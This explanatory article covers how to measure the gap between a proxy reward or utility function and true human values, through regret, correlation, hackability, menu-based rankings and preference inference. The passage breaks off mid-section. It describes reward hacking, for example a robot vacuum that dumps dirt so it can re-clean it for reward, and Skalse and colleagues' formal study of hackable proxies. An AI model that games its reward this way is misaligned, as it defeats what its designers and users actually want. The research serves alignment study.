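# Measuring how closely a utility function matches human values

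## Utility functions, reward functions and the cost of following the wrong one

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes someone prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them, or related functions called reward functions, to specify what a machine should aim for. Both uses are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims agree with those of the people they serve. Hardly anyone can write down everything they care about, so developers give a system a simpler function and hope that it comes close. The problem is then to measure how close the simpler function is, and to determine which of two such functions is closer.

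The *true utility function*, or H, represents what the human or humans want. A *proxy* is a utility or reward function that an AI optimises in place of H. The tools for comparing the two come from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores.

### Preferences over lotteries

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This order doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering the traveller a lottery, which in decision theory means any option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities. Here the outcomes are a trip to Cardiff and a trip to Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance of Cardiff until the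 traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add up the results. Here that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Why should anyone's preferences follow such a formula? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944, starting from four conditions:

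- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

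Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value is always higher for the preferred lottery. (Whether real people's preferences meet them is a separate and disputed matter.)

They also proved that preferences determine the utility function only up to a *positive affine transformation*, which means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences. The following example uses three outcomes and three candidate functions.

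| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second function | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| Third function | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The second function is 20 times the first, plus 5. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 1 on the first function and 25 on the second, which in both cases equals the utility of the middle outcome. If the chance of the best outcome rises to 60%, the lottery's expected utility rises to 1.2 on the first function and 29 on the second, so it beats the middle outcome on both. The two functions rank all lotteries the same way, because the second expected utility is always 20 times the first, plus 5. The third function keeps the same order of outcomes but expresses different preferences. On it, the coin toss has an expected utility of 2 and the middle outcome has a utility of only 1, so a person with these utilities would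 take the gamble.

A utility of 45 is therefore not "nine times as good" as a utility of 5, because the zero point and the unit are free choices, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only the ratios between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes. On the first two functions, the middle outcome lies halfway between the worst and the best, and it would still do so with any other zero point and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that options therefore have no absolute utility without further assumptions, and that the utilities of two people have no common unit. This makes it hard to compare H with a proxy, since the result of subtracting one from the other depends on two arbitrary choices of scale.

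### Rewards, returns and policies

An outcome can include everything that happens in a year, but developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning usually score something much smaller. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is always in some *state*, which might consist of its position, its battery charge and the patches of floor that are still dirty. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward or returning to its charger, and ends up in a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The state, the action and the next state make up a *transition*. A *reward function* gives each transition a number, such as 2 when a dirty patch becomes clean, −1 when the robot hits a chair leg, and 0 otherwise.

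The *return* is the sum of these rewards over time, with later ones shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that cleans two patches and then hits a chair gets 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × (−1) = 2.99. If it hits the chair first and then cleans the two patches, it gets −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.42.

A *policy* is a rule for how the robot acts in each state, for example "below 20% charge, go to the charger; otherwise drive to the nearest dirty patch". It may also assign probabilities to several actions. Wheels slip and people move chairs, so one policy can lead to many histories (complete sequences of states and actions). A policy is therefore a lottery over histories, and its expected return is the expected utility of that lottery if each history's utility is its return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has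 a higher expected return.

### Whole histories and single steps

Some preferences can be represented by a utility function over histories but not by a reward function over single steps. Suppose the owners want the robot to clean exactly one of two rooms tonight, the kitchen or the hall, and don't mind which. The robot passes through the kitchen and then the hall, and it either cleans each room or drives through it. For cleaning only the kitchen to score higher than cleaning nothing, cleaning the kitchen must get a higher reward than driving through it. By the same argument, cleaning the hall must get a higher reward than driving through it. Cleaning both rooms therefore gets the highest total reward. No choice of rewards avoids this as long as the state records only which room the robot is in. A utility function over whole evenings can represent the owners' preference by giving 1 to evenings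 when the robot cleans exactly one room and 0 to the rest.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what separates utility functions from reward functions. They begin with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies directly and gives each history a utility u. The reward for each step can then be defined as the increase in u when the next transition happens. But this increase can depend on everything that came before, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

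For a reward that depends on the latest transition alone, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories A and B and put the same transition t in front of both. The condition is that the gap in preference between them must shrink or stay the same by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if utility can take the form

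u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The two-room wish violates the fifth condition. After the robot has cleaned the kitchen, the owners' preference for a clean hall turns into a preference against it, and no factor between 0 and 1 turns a positive gap into a negative one.

Their theorem builds on *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which showed that "memoryless" preferences, meaning those that a shared first step never reverses, lead to a reward for each transition and a multiplier on the return that follows. Recovering the ordinary sum of rewards required a stronger condition.

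One remedy is to enlarge the state. If the robot's state includes whether it has cleaned the kitchen, a reward function can express the two-room wish. Another remedy is to give up step-by-step rewards, for example by scoring whole histories. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing down an objective by the orderings of policies that each can express. Arbitrary functions from whole histories to numbers capture many natural goals, but they are generally intractable to optimise. Subramani and colleagues argue that no format is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. So H may well be a function over histories while the proxy scores single steps. In that case, some of the distance between them comes from the format and would remain however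 carefully the developer chose the numbers.

### Where proxies come from, and what they cost

Many proxies are hand-written. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a standard simulated walking task that rewards staying upright and moving forward, and subtracts a penalty for effort. They warn that a poorly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the system collects reward in ways its designer never intended. The vacuum cleaner's reward function above allows this because it gives 2 whenever a dirty patch becomes clean. A robot that can empty its dustbin onto the carpet can collect another 2 each time it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again.

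The other main source is a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on human judgements to score an AI's behaviour or outputs. Often, people pick the better of two samples of behaviour, and training adjusts the network so that it tends to score the chosen sample higher. This suits tasks that are hard to describe but easy to judge. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2017 reward model that researchers used to train a simulated agent to do backflips. Developers can also learn rewards from demonstrations or goal states, and Yu and colleagues describe methods that use feedback from language models instead of people.

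A proxy does harm through the choices it leads to, and the usual measure of that harm is *regret*: the true utility lost by following the proxy's choice when a better one was available. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has three policies open to it, with these expected utilities and proxy scores:

| Policy | True utility (H) | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean while the owners are out | 10 | 8 |
| Clean at night | 4 | 9 |
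| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |

The proxy counts only dirt, and there is slightly more of it at night. A robot that maximises the proxy cleans at night, which gives the owners 4 when they could have had 10, so the regret is 6. Regret changes with the unit of H, so *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides it by the range of H from the worst policy to the best. The result here is 6/10, or 0.6, and it would stay the same if every true utility were multiplied by 20 and then increased by 5.

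Definitions of the loss from following the wrong function differ in which policies they compare. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares the best policy for the true function with the best policy for the proxy. Skalse and colleagues compare any two policies where the second scores at least as high as the first on the proxy, and measure the true utility lost in moving from the first to the second. Their definition therefore also covers a system that has improved its proxy score without reaching the maximum.

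Regret also depends on which options are available. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and its behaviour looks faultless. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. If the true utilities of A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, regret rises from 0 to 6 although neither function has changed. A trained system's behaviour can also make a correct reward look wrong, if training failed to optimise it.

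### Correlation and distance

For these reasons, Gleave and colleagues compare the functions themselves, without training anything. Their basic tool is *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together in a straight-line relation. To calculate it, one subtracts each list's average from its scores, multiplies the two results for each outcome, and averages the products. One then divides that average by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each list is spread. The scores (0, 1, 2) have a correlation of 1 with (5, 25, 45), of 0.5 with (0, 2, 1), and of −1 with (2, 1, 0). Subtracting the averages removes any added constant, and dividing by the standard deviations removes any positive multiplier, so positive affine transformations don't change the correlation.

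The correlation depends on how the outcomes are weighted. The correlation between (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) is 0.5 when all three outcomes count equally. It rises to about 0.76 if the first outcome gets 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, though the two functions still disagree about which outcome is best. Such a set of weights, which someone has to choose, is called a *coverage distribution*.

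A correlation is high when two functions are similar, whereas a distance should be low. Mathematicians call a distance d a *pseudometric* if it has four properties:

- The distance from anything to itself is zero.
- No distance is negative.
- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x.
- Going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly, which is the triangle inequality.

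A full metric also requires that only identical things be at distance zero. This is undesirable for utility functions, because different lists of utilities, such as (0, 1, 2) and (5, 25, 45), can represent the same preferences. Reward functions can differ harmlessly in even more ways. For example, potential shaping changes individual rewards but never changes which policies are best.

The straight-line distance between two lists of numbers is a full metric, but Skalse and colleagues point out that it can be a very poor measure of how much preferences differ. It puts (0, 1, 2) far from (0, 100, 200), which represents the same preferences, and (0, 0.01, 0.02) very close to (0.02, 0.01, 0), which represents the opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues use the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation. This is a pseudometric, and it gives distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three pairs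 with correlations of 1, 0.5 and −1.

The triangle inequality makes it possible to evaluate many learned rewards without consulting the true reward function each time, which may take a lot of work, for instance because it requires human judgement. Gleave and colleagues suggest doing that work once, to build a stand-in whose distance from the true function is at most some small ε. Researchers can then easily compare any number of learned rewards with the stand-in, and each one's distance from the true function is at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

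Regret is not a pseudometric, because it is not symmetric. In the vacuum cleaner's case, the robot loses 6 out of a range of 10 on H, or 0.6, by following the proxy. If the proxy were the true function and the robot followed H, it would clean during the day and lose 9 − 8 = 1 out of a range of 9, or about 0.11. A symmetric distance gives the same number for both cases, so it cannot equal the regret in each, although it may be an upper bound on both.

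## Why "more aligned" has no single meaning

Suppose a developer has two candidate proxies, P and Q, and wants to use whichever is closer to the true utility function H. In this invented example, an AI can bring about any one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | H | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 |

P scores B far too high and is otherwise nearly right. Q gets the best outcome right but puts the other three in reverse order. Five ordinary ways of comparing them with H give conflicting answers:

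| Measure | P | Q | Closer to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 6.08 | 5.66 | Q |
| Correlation, all outcomes weighted equally | 0.77 | 0.71 | P |
| Pairs of outcomes in the right order | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | P |
| Regret when all four outcomes are available | 6 | 0 | Q |
| Regret when A is unavailable | 0 | 4 | P |

### Where the five results come from

The straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. P differs from H by 1 at A and by 6 at B, which gives √(1 + 36) = 6.08. Q differs by 4 at B and by 4 at D, which gives √(16 + 16) = 5.66. But if we double Q's scores to (20, 0, 4, 8), its distance rises to 13.56. If we instead subtract 1 from each of P's scores, P's distance falls to 5.57 and P becomes closer than Q. Neither change alters any preference, so Q came out closer only because of the arbitrary scale and zero point chosen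 for each function.

Such changes don't affect correlation. The scores differ from their function's average by (6, 0, −2, −4) for H, (3.75, 4.75, −3.25, −5.25) for P and (6, −4, −2, 0) for Q. The products with H's differences sum to 50 for P and 40 for Q, so the correlation is 50/√(56 × 74.75) = 0.77 for P and 40/√(56 × 56) = 0.71 for Q. P's correlation is higher partly because the true utility of B happens to equal H's average, so P's big mistake on B adds nothing to the sum of products and lowers the correlation only by widening P's spread. Unequal weights can reverse the order. If A and B get 40% of the weight each, and C and D get 10% each, the correlation is 0.57 for P and 0.83 for Q.

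The share of correctly ordered pairs uses no scale. P gets only A and B the wrong way round, while Q gets all three pairs among B, C and D wrong. This measure counts a mistake that causes a loss of 6 the same as one that causes a loss of 2. It too depends on which pairs are tested. Of the three pairs that include A, Q gets all three right and P gets only two. *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, warns more broadly that a test set shows only that a reward function is accurate on data like the test data, and that optimising the function moves the system towards other cases.

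Regret measures how much true utility is lost when the AI doesn't choose the best available outcome. With all four outcomes available, an AI that maximises Q chooses A and loses nothing, while one that maximises P chooses B and loses 10 − 4 = 6. Without A, maximising P leads to B, the best remaining outcome, while maximising Q leads to D and loses 4. These figures assume that the AI always finds the outcome with the highest score. If it optimises weakly, picking at random between its two highest-scoring outcomes, then with all four available P yields an average true utility of (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and Q yields (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

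How bad a result is also depends on what we compare it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an outcome can fall short of the best one and still be beneficial. Their threshold between benefit and harm is the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI. If C would happen without the AI, that value is 2, and P's choice of B is an improvement of 2 despite its regret of 6. When A is unavailable, Q chooses D, which leaves people 2 worse off than they would be without the AI. An owner who mainly wants to avoid harm might therefore prefer P, even if they expect A to be available most of the time.

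### What a definition has to fix

People who use the word "alignment" may not be comparing the same kind of thing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 paper, argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one conception it describes, a system is misaligned whenever its outputs are not the most competent possible. An AI that had exactly the utility function H but planned badly would then count as misaligned.

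In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) separate the two problems. They require that an AI's alignment and capabilities can occur in any combination, and that alignment is perfect if and only if the AI and its principal (the person it acts for) have identical preferences. To measure alignment, they shift and rescale both utility functions to a standard form, take a distance between the results, and subtract half of it from 1. With averages as the zero points, standard deviations as the units and equal weights, P scores 0.66 and Q scores 0.62.

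Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that other weights are possible, and consider counting only the outcomes that self-interested players would settle on. They decide against it because those outcomes depend on how capable the players are, so the measure of alignment would also partly reflect capability. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare preferences, but a weaker one for a developer who wants to know what will happen after deployment.

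To settle whether P or Q is closer to H, a definition has to fix at least these things:

- whose values H represents;
- whether the comparison is between two functions or between a person's wishes and a system's behaviour, which also depends on its beliefs and abilities;
- the zero point and the unit of each function;
- which differences between functions to ignore because they never affect behaviour;
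- which outcomes may be available, and whether lotteries over them count as options;
- how much weight each outcome, pair or set of options gets;
- how strongly the system optimises, and what it does when two options tie;
- whether to judge the result against the best available outcome, the worst one, or what would have happened without the AI;
- whether the ranking must be *complete*, so that any two candidates can be compared, or may be *partial* and leave some of them unranked.

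### Agreement on every comparison

Much of this list would be unnecessary if we accepted only proxies that never contradict H. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied that standard. They call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

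where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. If there are no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*, and no switch that increases the return on the proxy can decrease the true return. The same test works for utility functions if we compare expected utilities. Both candidates fail it, P because it reverses A and B, and Q because it reverses B and D. The test therefore rejects P and Q without telling us which is closer.

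Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results either, because the definition forbids reversals but allows ties. The function (10, 10, 2, 0) never reverses H's order of any two outcomes, but it ties A and B, so an AI that maximises it may choose B and lose 6. In the extreme case, a function that gives every outcome the same score is unhackable with respect to any H. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *trivial* if all policies get the same return under it, and two functions *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order. This raises the question of whether a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true function.

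A proxy that leaves out some of what a person values can sometimes be unhackable. In one paper's example, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which are worth 2 together. Roughly, the details a designer leaves out must not together outweigh any single detail that stays in. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

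This works only when the robot's policies involve no chance. In the earlier example, three rooms are worth 1 each and the proxy ignores the kitchen. One policy cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The second policy is better for the owner, with an expected value of 1.5 against 1, but it scores lower on the proxy, with 0.5 against 1.

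Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

The reasoning is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to the result. Compare H with (10, 9, 2, 0), which puts all four outcomes in the right order:

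1. On H, B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D.
2. On the other function, B is as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D.
3. Halfway between is a lottery with a 65% chance of A. Its expected utility is 6.5 on both functions. That beats B on H, where B has 4, and loses to B on the other function, where B has 9.

If two utility functions value an option the same as different chances of the best outcome, they will disagree about whether some lottery is better than that option. They agree on every comparison only if both give the same chance for each option, in which case they express the same preferences.

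Stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, can't be mixed like this. In a hallway, tossing one coin to choose a direction differs from tossing a new coin at every step. For these policies, the proof relies on *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each visit count by its reward and adding the results gives the expected return, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless two functions share that direction, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other.

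The theorem also applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take one particular action in each state, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task can't be a safe stand-in for someone's broad values, because the two will always be hackable. They suggest restricting the policies, limiting the optimisation, or specifying behaviour by means other than rewards.

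The main exception is a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. For almost any finite set and any true reward function, Skalse and colleagues show that some proxy is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true function. The idea is to change the true function gradually towards reversing the order of two policies, and to stop when they tie. For example, raising B's score in H from 4 to 10 ties it with A and gives the function (10, 10, 2, 0) from above.

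The 2026 paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail of this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the only options are three lotteries that mix A and D in different proportions. A utility function can then rank them by their chance of A, rank them in the opposite order or make them all equal, which leaves nothing between full agreement and full reversal. For infinite sets without room for small changes in every direction, either outcome is possible. The 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* guarantees unhackability only for the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy and a reference policy, so it rules out a bad swap only between those two.

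Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy, even if no training process would find that policy. They propose softening it either by ignoring a reversal unless the true values differ by more than some amount, or by counting how many policies are out of order. For comparisons between single outcomes, these proposals rank P and Q in opposite ways. If we ignore reversals where the true values differ by 5 or less, Q has none left, while P still has one, with a difference of 6. If we count reversals, P has one and Q has three.

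The paper on world models, which is mainly about errors in an AI's predictions of its environment, suggests a third way. It counts a reversal only if the gap exceeds the tolerance on both sides. Applied to reward functions with a tolerance of 2, this would not count P's reversal of A and B, because P's scores for them differ by only 1. It would count Q's reversal of B and D, whose scores differ by 4 under both Q and H. But P's gap is in P's own units, and multiplying P by 3 would make its reversal count too.

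### At least as good on every menu

A more cautious approach is to compare the two candidates directly. Economists call a set of available options a *menu*. We could say that one function is closer to H than another only if choosing by it gives at least as much true utility on every menu. A proxy can meet this standard without being perfect, and we don't need to know which menus are likely to apply it.

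Economists who study temptation have worked out what this means for the functions themselves. Their problem is to compare what a person wants when planning ahead with what the person will choose later. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, define a utility function w as "more u-aligned" than w′ if, up to a positive affine transformation,

w = αu + (1 − α)w′ for some α between 0 and 1.

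Here u represents the person's considered preferences, so it corresponds to H. The function w is a mixture of u and a rival function w′. Sarver's (2024) lecture slides, *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete*, include the result that such a w does at least as well as w′ on every menu of lotteries, with ties broken in the person's favour.

The slides also sketch why the converse holds. Wherever u and w′ both favour one lottery over another, w must not favour the second, or it would do worse on the menu that contains only those two. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, w is then a combination of u and w′ with no negative weights, plus a constant. (The one special case is a w′ that expresses the exact opposite of u. Nothing can do worse than that.)

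An equal mixture of H and P is (9.5, 7, 2, 0). On this ranking, it is closer to H than P is. When the options are A and B, the mixture leads to A, whereas P leads to B. The mixture still makes mistakes. For example, it scores B at 7 and a coin toss between A and D at 4.75, although H scores the coin toss slightly higher, at 5 against 4. P makes the same mistake, so the mixture never does worse than P.

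P and Q, however, are unranked. H and Q both put A above B, so every mixture of the two does as well. P doesn't, so P is not a mixture of H and Q. Likewise, H and P both put B above C and Q doesn't, so Q is not a mixture of H and P. We can check this on the eleven menus that contain two or more of the four outcomes. Q does better on the four that include both A and B. P does better on {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} and {B, C, D}. On the other three, both lead to A.

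Leaving such a pair unranked can be right. Sarver gives the example of two savers who, when they plan ahead, care equally about spending now and spending later. Each has 1 unit of money and can either lock it away at 2% interest or put it in an open account that pays 3% if they don't spend it.

- The first saver expects to value later spending at 0.9 of present spending when the time comes, but will in fact value it at 0. She foresees that she would empty the open account, since 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1. She locks the money away and ends up with 1.02.
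- The second expects a weight of 0.98 and will have one of 0.9. He thinks he will leave the money alone, since 0.98 × 1.03 is more than 1. He chooses the open account, spends the money at once and gets only 1.

The gap between expected and actual weights is 0.9 for the first saver and 0.08 for the second, so the first is more naive by a score based on this gap. The first saver still does better in this decision, but the second does better in others, so the menu-based ranking leaves them unranked.

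Other economists have been similarly cautious. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), one rule for making group choices is "more aligned" than another on a given menu only if it agrees at least as much with every member, and it dominates the other only if this holds on all menus. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), one agent is more misaligned than another only if its interval of disagreement with the principal strictly contains the other's. Such definitions support firm conclusions, for instance that delegating to the more misaligned agent is never better for the principal. But they often can't rank two options, and a developer who has to ship either P or Q needs a ranking.

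Deciding whether P or Q is more aligned requires weighting the menus, and different reasonable weights can give different answers. Summed over the six menus of exactly two outcomes, total regret is 6 for P and 8 for Q. Over all eleven menus, it is 24 for P and 12 for Q. If B, C and D are always available and A is available with probability a, the expected regret is 6a for P and 4(1 − a) for Q. The two are equal at a = 0.4, and Q is the better choice when a is above that.

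Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, make this dependence central to when to hand decisions to an AI. Someone willing to delegate every possible decision needs an AI with near-perfect alignment. Under the paper's assumptions, once she learned what the AI believes and wants, it would have to share all her strict preferences between acts. Someone who delegates only certain kinds of decision can accept much more misalignment, as people do with a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

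But the AI may change which decisions come up, because it has options that a person lacks. Herrmann and colleagues therefore use one set of probabilities for the decisions a person would face and another for those the AI would face. In the example, if the AI were capable enough to raise the availability of A from 20% to 70%, P's expected regret would rise from 1.2 to 4.2 and Q's would fall from 3.2 to 1.2, with no change to either function.

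## Choosing what stands for human values

The comparison of P and Q assumed that H was known, with A worth 10, B 4, C 2 and D 0. In practice, a researcher has to infer those numbers from what a person does or says. The researcher can watch what the person chooses, ask them to compare outcomes, ask again after they have thought it over, or train a model on any of these and use its scores instead. These methods can give different numbers, in which case a proxy's measured distance from human values depends on which method the researcher picked.

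### What choices reveal

Suppose that A is an evening with friends, B an evening on the phone, C housework and D unpaid overtime. Mara picks her phone whenever it is an option. When it isn't, she picks friends over housework and housework over overtime. At least two explanations fit:

- Mara's utility function is P, which gives 10 to the phone and 9 to friends, and she always does what she wants most.
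- Mara's utility function is H, which gives 10 to friends and 4 to the phone. She reaches for the phone out of habit and otherwise chooses well.

Both explanations predict the same choice on all eleven menus, but they would lead an AI that plans Mara's evenings to opposite choices. If H is right and the AI uses P, Mara loses 6 every time both options are available. A researcher who took her choices at face value would find that P fits perfectly and that H is wrong.

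Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split behaviour into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns what a person wants into actions, including biased and mistaken ones. An observer who knows the person's policy π knows only that p(R) = π. Every reward function satisfies this equation with some planner, such as one that outputs π whatever the reward is. If p and R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. For example, someone who maximises R acts exactly like someone who wants −R and always does what they want least.

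More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the AI either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose an AI must choose between two options, each worth something between −1 and 1 to the person. Its largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the regret to 1, and no policy can limit it further.

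### Simplicity and rationality

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that it doesn't help here:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
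2. A few lines of code turn the policy into an absurd explanation. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. On this account, nobody ever makes a mistake.
3. Absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate R from −R.

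The proof covers only programming languages that can express these few operations briefly, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is far more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. Even for anchoring, where irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay for something, it would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

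People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set, rather than concluding that learning preferences is hopeless.

Even a weak assumption rules out many utility functions. For example, we might assume only that Mara does better, on average over the eleven menus, than someone who picks at random. Under H, her choices average 5.45 and random picks average 4. Under P, the figures are 9 and 5.25. Both functions therefore fit this assumption, while their negatives are ruled out. To decide between H and P, we need a stronger assumption, such as that plans made a week ahead reflect Mara's values better than what she does on the night. Then, if she arranges on Sunday to see friends on Friday and asks a flatmate to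 hide her phone, this is evidence for H. Someone who trusts impulses more than plans could watch the same week and choose P.

### What ideal data leave open

Most methods for learning rewards from behaviour assume a fixed link between what people want and what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what would remain unknown if the assumed link were exactly right and the data unlimited. They studied the three most common assumptions:

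- The person is optimal and takes only the best actions.
- The person is *Boltzmann-rational*. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), so better actions are more likely and mistakes become rarer as β grows.
- The person maximises *causal entropy*, which means the expected return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Optimal behaviour reveals the least, because it shows which policies are best but not, in general, how the others rank. When all four outcomes are available, someone with utility function H always picks A, and so does someone with Q, although the two disagree completely about the order of B, C and D. Skalse and Abate prove that such gaps exist in every environment except the smallest, which has one state and two actions.

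Mistakes carry more information. With β = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational person with utility function H picks A about 20 times as often as B, since exp(0.5 × 6) ≈ 20. A person with Q picks A about 148 times as often. An observer can calculate the gaps in utility from these frequencies. For this model and for causal entropy, Skalse and Abate prove that ideal data determine the order of all policies. The data leave open only potential shaping and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results for a given average. Neither matters while the environment stays the same.

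In a new environment, the second can matter a great deal. Suppose a cyclist can take a safe road, worth 1, or a short cut that is icy half the time. One reward function gives the short cut 2 when it is clear and −2 when it is icy. Another gives it 0 either way. The short cut averages 0 under both functions, so they predict the same behaviour, and no amount of data from these conditions could distinguish them. If the short cut later becomes icy only a tenth of the time, its average rises to 1.6 under the first function and stays at 0 under the second. The cyclist should then take the short cut according to the first function and the safe road according to the second.

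All this assumes that the model of behaviour is correct. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed chances of moving from one state to another, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Ignoring habit causes similar trouble. Mara picks her phone every time out of habit, but a Boltzmann model would infer that she strongly prefers it.

### Questions, reflection and trained models

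Asking Mara what she prefers may get round her habit. Researchers usually interpret such answers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

If one person answered enough questions in this way, researchers could recover that person's whole utility function up to an added constant, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

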